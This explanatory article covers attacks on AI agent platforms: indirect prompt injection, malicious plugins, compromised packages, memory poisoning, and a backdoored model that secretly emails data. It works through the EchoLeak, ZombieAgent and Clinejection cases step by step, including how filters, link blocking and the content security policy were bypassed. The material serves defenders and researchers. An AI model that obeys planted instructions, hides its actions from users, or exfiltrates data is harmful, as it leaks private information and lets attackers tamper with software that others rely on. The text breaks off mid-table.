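# How attackers get into AI agent platforms: prompt injection, malicious plugins and compromised components

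## Agent platforms and the ways into them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing actions and performing them through tools, usually over many steps. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions about a spreadsheet, an agent can open the spreadsheet, correct it, save it and email it to someone. To be of much use, an agent needs connections to outside resources, such as an email account, a code repository, the web or third-party software. An agent platform consists of the agent, the software that runs it, and its tools, connections, stored memory, extensions and permissions.

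Every connection may also be an entry point, which is any place where text or code that an outsider can influence reaches the agent or the machine it runs on. A foothold is the first control an attacker gains there, over the agent's behaviour or over code on the machine, and further steps follow from it. Break-ins to ordinary software often depend on a programming mistake. Agents can have such mistakes too, but an attacker can also change what they do with plain prose.

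### The parts of a platform

Suppose Ines, a developer at a small software company, has an assistant on her laptop for coding and office work. She asks it to fix a bug that a customer reported. The report is in the issue tracker of the company's public code repository, where anyone with an account can post.

The language model in her assistant only takes in and produces text. The controlling software, which engineers often call the harness, opens the bug report and reads or edits files. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries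 the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which may take hundreds of tool calls. By the time Ines's bug is fixed, the prompt contains her one-sentence request, the customer's report, several source files, some test output and perhaps two or three web pages about the error message.

The prompt already contains text when Ines starts typing. The developer news site InfoQ (2026) lists among the inputs to Codex an instruction file called AGENTS.md, which an agent reads automatically and treats as guidance, typically on how to build and test the project. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, reads such files too. It also has a memory, made up of notes that the model writes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences. According to Anthropic, the instruction files and notes both load at the start of every conversation, and the model treats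 them as context, not as enforced configuration. If Ines's instruction file forbids deleting files, the model will probably comply, but it could still delete them. To rule that out, she has to put a check in the harness, where it applies regardless of what the model decides.

Some of the assistant's tools come with the harness. Others come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The protocol's specification (2026) has each server declare the features it supports and makes the host, the application that runs the agent, responsible for enforcing security boundaries. Hosts vary in how much they enforce. Codex has a sandbox that limits the files and network connections a command can reach, but Bolin notes that it covers only the built-in tool for running commands, so tools from MCP servers have to set their own limits.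 An MCP server can also change its list of tools during a conversation.

Ines can extend the assistant further with skills and plugins. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads for one kind of task, such as preparing a quarterly report. A plugin is an installable bundle that may contain skills, commands, scripts and MCP server settings. She gets plugins from a registry, a catalogue also called a marketplace. According to Anthropic, an enabled plugin in Claude Code is part of every session, even if she never uses it. The names and descriptions of its skills are in the model's context on every turn, but the full text of a skill loads only when the skill is used. The plugin's MCP servers run alongside the session, as do its hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at set moments, such as after each edit.

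The harness and the MCP servers contain many packages, which are ready-made pieces of software that programmers build on, and the assistant installs more when a project needs them. Finally, the assistant has credentials, the passwords and access tokens that let it into the repository, the shared documents and the company's cloud account. A service that receives a valid token can't easily determine whether the request came from Ines, her assistant or somebody steering her assistant.

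### Why a model does not keep instructions and data apart

Nothing in the loop that Bolin describes reliably separates Ines's request from what the assistant comes across while carrying it out. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes the same problem in the telephone network, which once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. The fix was to move the control signals to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. Databases had a similar flaw. In an SQL injection attack, someone types part of a command in SQL, the usual language for database queries, into a web form that expects a name, and the database executes it. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that the name alludes to that attack.

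Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no such separation, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. In his example, a recruiter's system tells a model to score job applications, and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV asking for approval. The model receives both the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's sentence as text to continue, and it only predicts the next token (a word or word fragment).

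Harnesses label the parts of a prompt. In Codex, each item in the initial prompt has the role of system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority. But the model receives these labels in the same sequence as the rest of the text, and it has to be trained to give them weight. David C describes such training, along with methods of marking text as data, as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. These measures make an attack less likely to work. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reports that many agents get the order of trust backwards in practice. They should trust the developer most, then the operator, then the user, and text from the environment least, yet tool output usually returns to the agent's planning with no label showing how little it should be trusted.

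Early work on prompt injection focused on users typing crafted prompts into a chatbot. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) described attacks in which the user is the victim, and named them indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in content that the model is likely to retrieve while working for the user, and needs no access to the user's account or to the model. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat (then running on GPT-4), code-completion tools and their own test applications. When a user opened Bing Chat beside a web page, instructions on the page could affect the model even if the user couldn't see them.

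The paper also classifies the ways to deliver an injection. An attacker can leave text on a website or in a code repository for a model to read, send it by email, or trick people into pasting it themselves. A short first instruction can tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, and an image can hide text from a filter. The paper's demonstrations show that the attack is possible but don't measure how often it works. Its more lasting contribution is the analogy that, for a model with tools, processing untrusted text resembles running untrusted code. Ines's bug report fits this analogy, because a stranger can describe a real crash and add a paragraph asking coding assistants to take some extra step.

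David C and OpenAI disagree about how rare better models can make successful prompt injection. David C thinks it may never have a complete fix. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after "confused deputy", the older term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. OpenAI is more hopeful in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). Models have become less vulnerable to crude early attacks, such as a direct command in a Wikipedia article, and attackers have turned to something closer to social engineering, with plausible business emails that claim an authority the sender doesn't have. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist this better than a human employee, though it adds that such a model won't always be feasible or affordable. Like David C, it wouldn't rely on the model alone to keep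 a platform safe, and it also designs its products to limit the damage when manipulation succeeds.

### Three kinds of foothold

Attackers can get in by planting text for the model to read, but they also have methods that depend less on the model following malicious instructions. It helps to group all these methods by what the attacker controls.

With steering text, the attacker controls only words. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026; the letters stand for "systematization of knowledge", a common label for surveys in computer security) gives an invented case similar to Ines's. A user asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up. One project's description file contains an instruction for AI assistants to download and run a program, and the assistant adds this to its plan and runs the program. The attacker never accesses the machine directly and has to rely on the model to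 act. The damage is limited, at least at first, to what the assistant's tools and credentials allow. David C advises assuming the worst case, that the attacker might as well have direct access to those tools.

An extension combines text and code. If Ines installs a malicious plugin, its skill descriptions enter the model's context, and its hooks and MCP servers run as programs on her laptop. Anthropic warns that a plugin from any marketplace, including its own official one, can run code with the user's privileges. The attacker can therefore do harm through the code without misleading the model, or steer the model through the text even when the code looks clean on inspection. A remote MCP server runs no code on the laptop, but it still supplies text, since the harness puts its tool descriptions into the prompt. Chu cites hidden instructions in such descriptions as a way to steal data. Unlike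 an attack through steering text, an attack through an extension requires somebody to install or connect it.

A compromised package can do harm without its code ever passing through the model, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not stop it. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the supply chains that agents draw on while they run, points out that common package managers let a package execute code during installation. Even if the assistant picks a legitimate tool, one of the tool's indirect dependencies can run harmful code before the tool is first used.

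| Foothold | What the attacker controls | Must the model go along? | What the attacker can reach at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering text | Words in something the agent reads | Yes | The agent's tools and credentials |
| Extension | Words in the prompt, usually also code | Only for the part that works through text | The agent's tools, plus whatever the code's account can reach |
| Component that runs as code | A program | No | Whatever the account that runs it can reach |

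One way into an agent platform can open another. Yang and colleagues imagine a travel assistant that searches the web for hotels in Berlin, reads a blog post about a corporate discount, and installs the malicious software library that the post recommends. Some attackers don't need the blog post, because models sometimes generate plausible names for packages that don't exist. An attacker can register such a name in advance and wait for an agent to install the package.

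The sorting matters because a defence against one foothold may miss another. Chu proves that a control that examines only one layer of a platform does not detect an attack whose payload appears only in a different layer. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, so it shows little about how real products perform, many of which examine several layers at once. The result does fit the cases above, since a filter that checks incoming email for suspicious instructions will not detect a bad package.

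### How integrations multiply routes

An attacker who steers an agent with text needs a source, which is some way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. OpenAI borrowed these terms from an older method of software analysis. Course slides from UT Austin list typical sources for a coding agent, including emails, web pages, proposed code changes and packages that an attacker might control. The sinks they list include running commands, changing files and calling cloud services.

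A route is a path from one entry point to one capability that can do harm if misused. If outsiders can write to S sources and the agent has C such capabilities, there are at most S × C routes, one for each pairing of source and capability.

Ines's assistant reads two sources that outsiders can write to, bug reports and web pages. The company's shared documents don't count, because only her colleagues can edit them. The assistant has three capabilities that could do harm: running commands on her laptop, changing code in the repository, and editing or deleting the shared documents. Each pairing of a source with a capability is a possible route for an attacker, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 routes. Then she connects her email so that the assistant can answer the customer as well. This adds a third source, since anyone can write to her, and a fourth capability, sending mail in her name, which brings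 the total to 3 × 4 = 12 routes.

| Capability | Bug reports | Web pages | Inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run commands | existing | existing | new |
| Change code | existing | existing | new |
| Edit or delete documents | existing | existing | new |
| Send mail | new | new | new |

One connector has doubled the number of routes. In general, an integration that adds one source and one capability adds S + C + 1 routes, here 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. A connector that could only read mail would have added three, and one that could only send it would have added two. The bottom row of the table is easy to overlook. Ines connected her account so that her assistant could deal with her email, but a stranger's bug report can now cause the assistant to send email.

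The figure is an upper bound because a platform may block some of the pairs. The harness might require Ines to approve each outgoing message, or remove the tool for running commands from any session that has opened a web page. Defensive designs mostly work by removing such pairs. If the list omits a source, such as the comments in a downloaded file, the bound is too low.

Twelve routes don't necessarily carry twice the risk of six, because the count doesn't reflect how easily an outsider can write to a source, how often the model follows what it finds there, or how much harm the capability can do. A single route to the company's release credentials may matter more than ten that end in a spoiled draft. Formal measurements of attack surface are meant to include weights of this sort. The count also leaves out attacks through compromised code, because a malicious package on the laptop isn't confined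 to the four capabilities in the table. The count is useful for comparing a system before and after a change, and it shows why a connector that looks harmless alone can need closer review.

### Willison's condition for data theft

A source and a capability are enough for many kinds of harm. Stealing private data by steering an agent takes three conditions, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta: the agent can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally in a way that could send the data out. An attacker can then plant instructions in the untrusted content for the agent to find the data and send it.

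The last requirement is easier to meet than it sounds. Willison points out that any web request is enough, including one that loads an image, and so is a link that the user clicks, because a web address can contain the stolen text. Ines's assistant met all three requirements before she connected her email. It could read the company's documents, it read strangers' bug reports, and it could fetch web pages. The email connector meets all three on its own, since a mailbox holds private messages, accepts mail from anyone and sends mail out. Willison's example of a single integration that meets all three is an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub, which could read public bug reports and private repositories and publish proposed changes.

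If any one of the three properties is missing, this kind of theft fails. Willison says companies that fixed such flaws usually did so by blocking the route by which data could leave, but that they can't do this for users who combine tools themselves. His claim that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent with all three properties now needs some qualification. OpenAI reports that most of the attempts it knows of to extract secrets from ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, though this is the company's account of its own product. Even if most attempts fail, theft remains possible wherever an agent has all three properties.

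The condition covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*. He welcomed Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, which also considers whether an agent can change things. It adds two further dangers, which are actions that an attacker forces the agent to take on the user's behalf and the disruption of systems. An assistant with no private data could still insert a flaw into a public software library that thousands of companies use, delete shared documents, or run up a large computing bill. Exposure to untrusted content is enough for some of the harms that Greshake and colleagues described. For example, a planted instruction can mislead the user by making a model misreport what a document contains. They also foresaw instructions that spread like a computer worm, from one assistant's outgoing mail to the next assistant's inbox.

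The condition also covers only thefts that pass through the model. A malicious package on Ines's laptop can read her access tokens and send them away without the assistant's help, even if the assistant has never read text from a stranger.

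## An email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak files

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's email, documents and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could use Copilot to steal internal data by sending an employee a single email. The researchers named the attack EchoLeak and made it public in June 2025, a month after Microsoft finished its fix. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes each step of the attack. The attack met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft in a widely used commercial product.

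### How the email reached the model

When an employee asks Copilot a question, software first searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but anyone can add text to the material it searches by emailing an employee.

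The attacker still needs the search to pick out the malicious email. Many such systems turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which places passages with similar meanings close together. They then retrieve the passages closest to the question. Ravia's team didn't know whether Copilot worked this way, but assumed it did. If so, a short email about one subject would be retrieved only for questions near that subject. The team therefore wrote a very long email, which the system would split into pieces. Each piece had a heading on an everyday matter, such as onboarding, leave of absence or common HR questions, followed by the same instructions. In the team's demonstration, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics. An employee could set off the attack by asking about parental leave, without ever opening the email.

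Ravia calls this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to click on anything. The attacker still has to wait for the victim to ask Copilot a question.

Once the email was in the prompt, its instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information available and put it in a web address. The attack could not extract a company's whole archive at once, because the model could use only what was in its context: the conversation so far, the files retrieved for the question, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. But when an employee asked Copilot about a confidential project, the context included confidential files. Ravia calls this problem an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use data that the source should not have access to.

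### Why the protections failed

Microsoft had a classifier to stop malicious emails before they reached the model. Ravia's team got past it by writing the instructions as if for the human recipient, with no mention of AI or Copilot. Ravia blames a shortage of good training data, since an injection can use any topic, tone or language. But a larger data set might not be enough, because the email read like an ordinary business request and did harm only because a model acted on it.

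Copilot also removed links to outside websites from its answers. The answers use Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, which allows several ways of writing a link. The filter blocked links written the usual way but missed a form that puts the address separately from the link's text. The employee would still have had to click such a link. But Markdown images can be written the same way, and a browser loads an image as soon as the answer appears. The browser's request for the image would carry the stolen text to the attacker's server.

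The browser blocked the image at first because the attacker's server wasn't in the content security policy for Copilot's web page, which lists the sites the page may load things from. The policy did include many of Microsoft's own services, so the researchers looked for one that would fetch an outside address on request. They found a SharePoint service that did so if the employee first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, and then a Teams service that did so unconditionally. The browser sent its request to the Teams service, which then contacted the attacker's server.

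Copilot normally cites its sources, which could have led a suspicious employee to the email. The planted text asked the "recipient" never to refer to the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, and the model did not cite it.

The link filter and the list of allowed sites failed because of ordinary web security mistakes, which engineers know how to correct. The classifier and the citations are harder to fix because both relied on software to identify the purpose of a piece of text.

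### Microsoft's fix and the question of victims

Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so it could fix the flaw in May 2025 without asking customers to install anything. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft is in the best position to know, though outsiders can't check its claim. On the evidence, EchoLeak was a working attack that researchers found before criminals used it.

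The details of the fix are less certain. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, reports that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from external content, and that there are new options for restricting its use of external messages. The study used only public information and did not reproduce the attack. Both changes make sense as responses to it, but a Copilot that ignores outside mail can't help with a customer's complaint.

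Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Ravia presents the attack as the first of its kind in a major AI application, while Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's report, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions can be right. Data had leaked through Markdown links before, but by Ravia's account the earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or severely limited what could be stolen. Aim Security had a commercial interest in distinguishing this attack from earlier ones, because it sold protection against scope violations.

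### Two connections that made one route

EchoLeak depended on Copilot having access to both the mailbox and the company's internal files. That access let a stranger's emailed instructions end up in the same prompt as a confidential file. Without outside email, a stranger would have had no way to instruct Copilot, and without the files, there would have been little worth stealing. Similarly, the Teams service, which was built to show previews, became useful to an attacker only once Copilot's page trusted it.

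Reddy and Gujral recommend separating internal from external sources, so that Copilot answers from internal ones by default and uses external ones only when the user asks for them. Copilot would then never retrieve a stranger's email to answer an employee's question about parental leave. The protection would be weaker for a request such as "compare this supplier's offer with our budget", which needs both kinds of source.

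The number of possible attack routes also grows with the number of outside apps that users can connect to ChatGPT, because the apps share one conversation. Wang, Jha and Lin found in *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) that text from one app stays in the conversation and can later cause harm through another app that the user calls. There were 122 such apps in December 2025 and 888 in May 2026. Nobody connects them all, but a reviewer checking every pair would have had 7,381 to examine in December and 393,828 in May. Reviewing each app alone would be feasible but would miss this kind of attack.

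### New exits after old ones close

Researchers have repeatedly found new ways to get data out after a vendor blocked an earlier one. In the ShadowLeak attack, a crafted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a connected Gmail account for sensitive data and send it to the attacker's web address. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, the request carrying the data came from OpenAI's servers instead of the user's browser, so a company monitoring its own computers might not detect it.

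To stop such attacks, OpenAI barred ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address it had been given. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way round this restriction. The attacker supplies a ready-made address for every letter and digit, and ChatGPT spells out the stolen text by opening the matching addresses in order. OpenAI patched the flaw on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. A later demonstration against Anthropic's Claude used the same idea, with alphabetical links that let an attacker extract the assistant's stored memories letter by letter. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) lists it among the research of July 2026.

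OpenAI also warns ChatGPT users before they open a link that it hasn't verified. It promises only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the link's address, and doesn't guarantee that the page is safe. Microsoft has had to fix Copilot again. Its *CVE-2026-42824* describes another command injection flaw that let an outsider obtain information from Copilot over a network, in almost the same words the company used for EchoLeak.

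### Four reports brought together in July 2026

In *AI agent security* (July 2026), Constantin wrote that four recent pieces of research revealed the same flaw. The original reports have less in common than that. One describes no attack, and only the report on memory describes an attack that works much like EchoLeak.

| Subject | Entry point | Result | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome | Another browser extension that can run scripts on claude.ai | A fake click starts a task that reads the user's mail, latest document or calendar | Anthropic closed the report as covered by an earlier one; no patch by 14 July |
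| Poisoned memory | One email | The agent stores a false memory without telling the user and acts on it later | None known |
| Backdoored model | The model's own weights | The model tries to email confidential data away while answering normally | None to give: the researcher built the backdoor himself |
| Changing connectors | Connectors that gain new powers after a user has connected them | A count of changes, with no attack | None needed |

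Claude for Chrome is an Anthropic extension that works inside the user's browser, which is already logged in to email and other services. In April another security company, LayerX, found that any script running on the claude.ai website could send the extension instructions. Anthropic then limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks, so attackers could no longer write their own instructions. Manifold Security found that a script could still start those tasks, because the extension didn't check whether a click came from a person. The Hacker News (2026) inspected the code of version 1.0.80 and confirmed that the check was missing, which makes Manifold's report the best corroborated of the four.

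By default, the user still has to approve the task. In "Act without asking" mode it runs immediately, and Manifold raises its severity score from 7.7 to 9.6. Manifold demonstrated the fake click, but an attacker would presumably need another step to extract the mailbox's contents. Anthropic told Manifold that the earlier LayerX report "remains open pending a complete fix". Anthropic later marked its internal report as resolved, but Manifold found the relevant code unchanged eight releases after the version it had first reported. Unlike EchoLeak, which relied on planted prose, this attack starts from malicious code in the browser.

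The report on a backdoored model, published on 22 June, resembles EchoLeak even less. Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, trained a small open model on about 200 artificial examples, half of them ordinary conversations about pharmaceuticals. In the other half, confidential drug data prompted the model to email the data to a fixed address and then give a helpful answer that didn't mention the email. The email tool in his test sent nothing. Kaplan notes that the attack needs no untrusted text at the time of use, because the harmful instruction is already in the weights. His experiment shows that such a backdoor takes few resources to make, but not that anyone has distributed one in a popular model. He found no public evidence of governments supplying them to AI developers. His company, Origin, sells software that monitors what agents do on a user's machine, the defence he recommends.

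PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* covers six weeks of changes to the connectors that link these assistants to other services. Some connectors gained new tools, others wider permissions or the ability to change data. One change every nine minutes comes to roughly 6,700 across the whole catalogue over the six weeks, so a user with three connectors might see very few of them, and many are presumably harmless. The changes matter for attacks like EchoLeak because a connector that could only read data when the user approved it may later be able to send it.

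### Memory poisoning

An attacker who can write to an agent's memory can delay the theft. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, studied agents that keep notes about their users and also handle their email. In their attack, MemGhost, a single email must get the agent to save a false memory without revealing this in its reply, and the memory must change what the agent does in a later session. Suppose an email gets Ines's assistant to note that a supplier has new bank details. She asks for a summary of her inbox and gets a normal one that doesn't mention the new note. A month later she asks the assistant to prepare a payment to the supplier, and it uses the attacker's account number.

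The attacker gets only one try and can't see how the victim's agent reacts, so Zhang and colleagues did their trial and error on a copy of a typical agent on their own machines. They scored each test email by whether the agent saved the memory and whether its reply revealed the attack, then used the scores to train a model to write such emails. To test the results, they ran a real mail server and put one malicious message among ordinary ones. The attack succeeded in 87.5 per cent of 56 test cases on the agent OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4 per cent on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI and Anthropic now have newer models.

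Zhang and colleagues assume that users see only the agent's messages and don't routinely look at its memory. This seems realistic for most people, especially since some agents check the inbox on a schedule while nobody is watching. But the attack is easier to discover afterwards than EchoLeak was, because OpenClaw keeps its memory in readable text files, where a user who looked would find the false note.

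Attackers can also use an agent's memory to steal data. In *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026), a crafted email plants a memory that lies dormant until the user talks about money, health or another sensitive subject, and then makes the agent send the information out. Keeping untrusted text and private data in separate sessions would have worked against EchoLeak, but it doesn't stop this attack, because the memory carries over from the session with the email to the one with the private conversation.

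Companies already use a mild form of memory poisoning for marketing. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* reports that Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found more than 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies in 14 industries. Microsoft named the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". These real attempts by identifiable businesses are better evidence of everyday use than a laboratory test, though the count doesn't show how many assistants went on to give biased advice.

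### How often attackers try

Few figures have been published on indirect prompt injection in general. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), the security company Check Point reported in July 2026 that detections rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and came close to one per cent of all the prompts the company observed.

A detection means only that a filter flagged a prompt. The prompt may contain no planted text, and if it does, the model may have ignored it. Suppose a filter checks 100,000 prompts, of which 200 contain an injection. If it flags all 200 and wrongly flags 0.8 per cent of the rest, it reports 998 detections, about one per cent of all prompts, and four out of five are false alarms.

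The rise is harder to explain by false alarms. If the share of flagged prompts grew fivefold, it was about 0.2 per cent in March, so false alarms were at most about 0.2 per cent of prompts then. A filter with a constant error rate would not have produced a larger share of them in May, so something else must have increased. More attacks are a likely explanation, but Check Point may have made its filter more sensitive, or its customers may have begun using agents that read more email and web pages. Security teams testing their own systems would also add to the figure. If the number of detections grew fivefold, rather than their share, some of the growth may only reflect heavier traffic.

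Many detections can also come from a single attack. An attacker who sends the same text to 10,000 inboxes could produce 10,000 detections. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that when red teams, the testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses, collect many successful injections, these may be one attack repeated. In the research he describes, training agents on more such attacks left them easier to hijack.

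The count may leave out the most serious cases, because a successful attack has usually got past at least one filter. Microsoft's classifier didn't flag the EchoLeak email, so a count based on that classifier would have missed it. A rising number of detections can also mean that the filters are catching more of what they used to miss.

Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals are developing tools to use indirect prompt injection against AI agents. In the same month, SecurityWeek described an attack by researchers at Zenity that closely resembles EchoLeak. The attacker sends the victim an email containing invisible instructions. When the victim asks Claude's browser extension to summarise their latest messages, the attacker can take over the victim's accounts on several websites. Neither report establishes how many people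 have lost data this way. Counting them would require records of actual incidents that show what text the agent read, what it did next and what data left the system.

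## A GitHub issue that opened the way to Cline's release credentials

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations. On 17 February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of its command-line program, which also installed a second agent, OpenClaw. The attacker probably got the publishing credential by opening an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request, in Cline's public repository. A bot built on Anthropic's Claude read the issue's title and followed the instructions in it. The planted text was the first step of a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software at its source and the developer's users install the result. EchoLeak also used planted text, but to get data out of a company.

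In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan traces the route from the issue to the credentials. Cline's *Post-mortem* confirms the flaw and describes the same route.

### From an issue title to a command

Cline's maintainers added the bot on 21 December 2025 to answer and sort new issues, which developers call triage. It ran on GitHub Actions, a service for running automated jobs. Each job has a file that lists its steps. When a chosen event occurs, such as a new issue or a set time each night, GitHub starts a temporary machine, runs the steps and discards the machine. Projects use these jobs to test every code change and to publish releases.

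The triage job copied the issue's title straight into Claude's prompt, and two settings made this dangerous. One let anyone with a GitHub account trigger the bot, whereas Anthropic's ready-made component for such jobs normally responds only to people who can change the repository. The other gave Claude the Bash tool, which can run any command on the temporary machine.

Khan wrote an issue title that looked like an error message and told Claude to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address appeared to belong to Cline's repository. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that GitHub makes changes in anyone's copy of a repository reachable through the original's address, so the attacker needs no access to the original. The package contained a script that ran during installation, before Claude could inspect it.

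The attacker could now run code on a machine, but there was little there to steal. The job could read Cline's code and write to its issues, but couldn't change the code. The only secret directly exposed was the API key for Claude.

### The cache that connected two jobs

Each job starts on a fresh machine, so it has to fetch all the packages the project depends on. To save time, a job can store the folder of packages in a cache for later jobs to restore. Jobs find the stored folder by its key, a label that in Cline's case combined the name of the operating system with a hash (a short fingerprint) of the file listing the exact version of every package. When a maintainer changed that file, the key changed too, and the next job fetched the packages again.

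The fingerprint is computed only from the list, though, so the job can't use it to check what the folder contains. An attacker who can store a folder of malicious files under the right key can get the next job to restore it.

At the time, GitHub let every job on a repository's main branch write to the same cache, even jobs whose steps never used caching. The triage bot and the job that published a test version of Cline every night both ran on the main branch.

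An attacker still had to replace the genuine folder. Jobs can't overwrite a stored entry, and the triage job had no permission to delete one. But GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB. It used to do this once a day but has done it immediately since 20 November 2025. An attacker could upload more than 10 GB of junk, wait for GitHub to delete the genuine entries and store malicious ones under the same keys, all in a single run of the bot. Khan had already released a tool, Cacheract, that automates this.

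The nightly job started at about 2 a.m. UTC and restored whatever the cache held. Cacheract's files alter a standard step that runs at the end of a job, so the attacker's code would run again, this time on a machine with publishing tokens. The tokens were for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and for the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, where developers get Cline's extension for their code editor.

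The nightly tokens could also publish Cline's ordinary releases, even though those came from a separate job that didn't use the cache. The two marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, not to a single extension, and on npm Cline used one package for both kinds of release. Cline told Khan that its ordinary release job needed a maintainer's approval, but anyone with the token can publish from their own computer without running the job. A list of the triage bot's own tools and permissions would not have included publishing a release.

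### A private report and a public test copy

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting form and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, to the chief executive on 18 January and to the company's security address again on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes and later called its slow response to his reports unacceptable.

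By then someone else had apparently used the flaw. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed the events from a public archive of GitHub activity. Khan had run his tests on a public copy of Cline's repository, so anyone could read his test issues from 2 January. On 28 January an unknown account opened an issue in Cline's real repository with a title that closely followed Khan's. The account closed the issue five minutes later and changed the title to "user error".

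The unauthorised release came eight days after Khan's disclosure, and Snyk gives that as the date an attacker exploited the flaw. But the bot had been gone since 9 February, so any theft by this route must have happened before then. The attacker therefore can't have got the idea from Khan's article, but probably got it from his public test copy.

### The token that stayed active

Cline began replacing its tokens on the day of the disclosure. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working credentials for npm and OpenVSX, and Khan passed the warning on. The next day Cline replied that it had revoked all the old tokens and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases. But it had deleted the wrong npm token. Its staff had checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one.

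At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, somebody used this token to publish version 2.3.0, which was identical to version 2.2.3 except for an added installation script that fetched the latest OpenClaw. Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 19:23 UTC and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later. The bad release had been the newest version for almost eight hours.

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Automated jobs download packages too, so this isn't a count of affected people. SC Media reports that Microsoft saw a noticeable rise in OpenClaw installations started by Cline's package, so the script did work on some machines.

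Cline calls the added software benign, and Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* also rates the overall impact as low. Likhith, whose company StepSecurity sells tools for detecting such releases, is more worried because OpenClaw can run commands, read the user's files and keep running in the background after Cline is removed. He also cites a serious flaw that let outsiders control OpenClaw, but it affected versions before 2026.1.29, and the script installed the newest one. The harm was small mainly because of what the attacker chose to install, since the same token could have delivered a program that stole users' passwords.

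StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release after 14 minutes. A person's account had published it, and it lacked the signed record that links a package to its source code and build job. According to Likhith, Cline's earlier releases had used trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release from a recognised job without a stored token. The older, long-lived token still worked after Cline adopted this safer method. Cline now uses only trusted publishing.

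### What Khan showed and what the attacker did

Khan tested the first part of the attack on his own copy, using his own key for Claude. He inferred the rest from Cline's job files and his experience with other projects. There is good but circumstantial evidence that somebody carried out the whole attack.

| Step | Khan's evidence | Evidence of a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| The title makes the bot run code | Worked in every attempt on his copy | An unknown account posted a similar title on 28 January |
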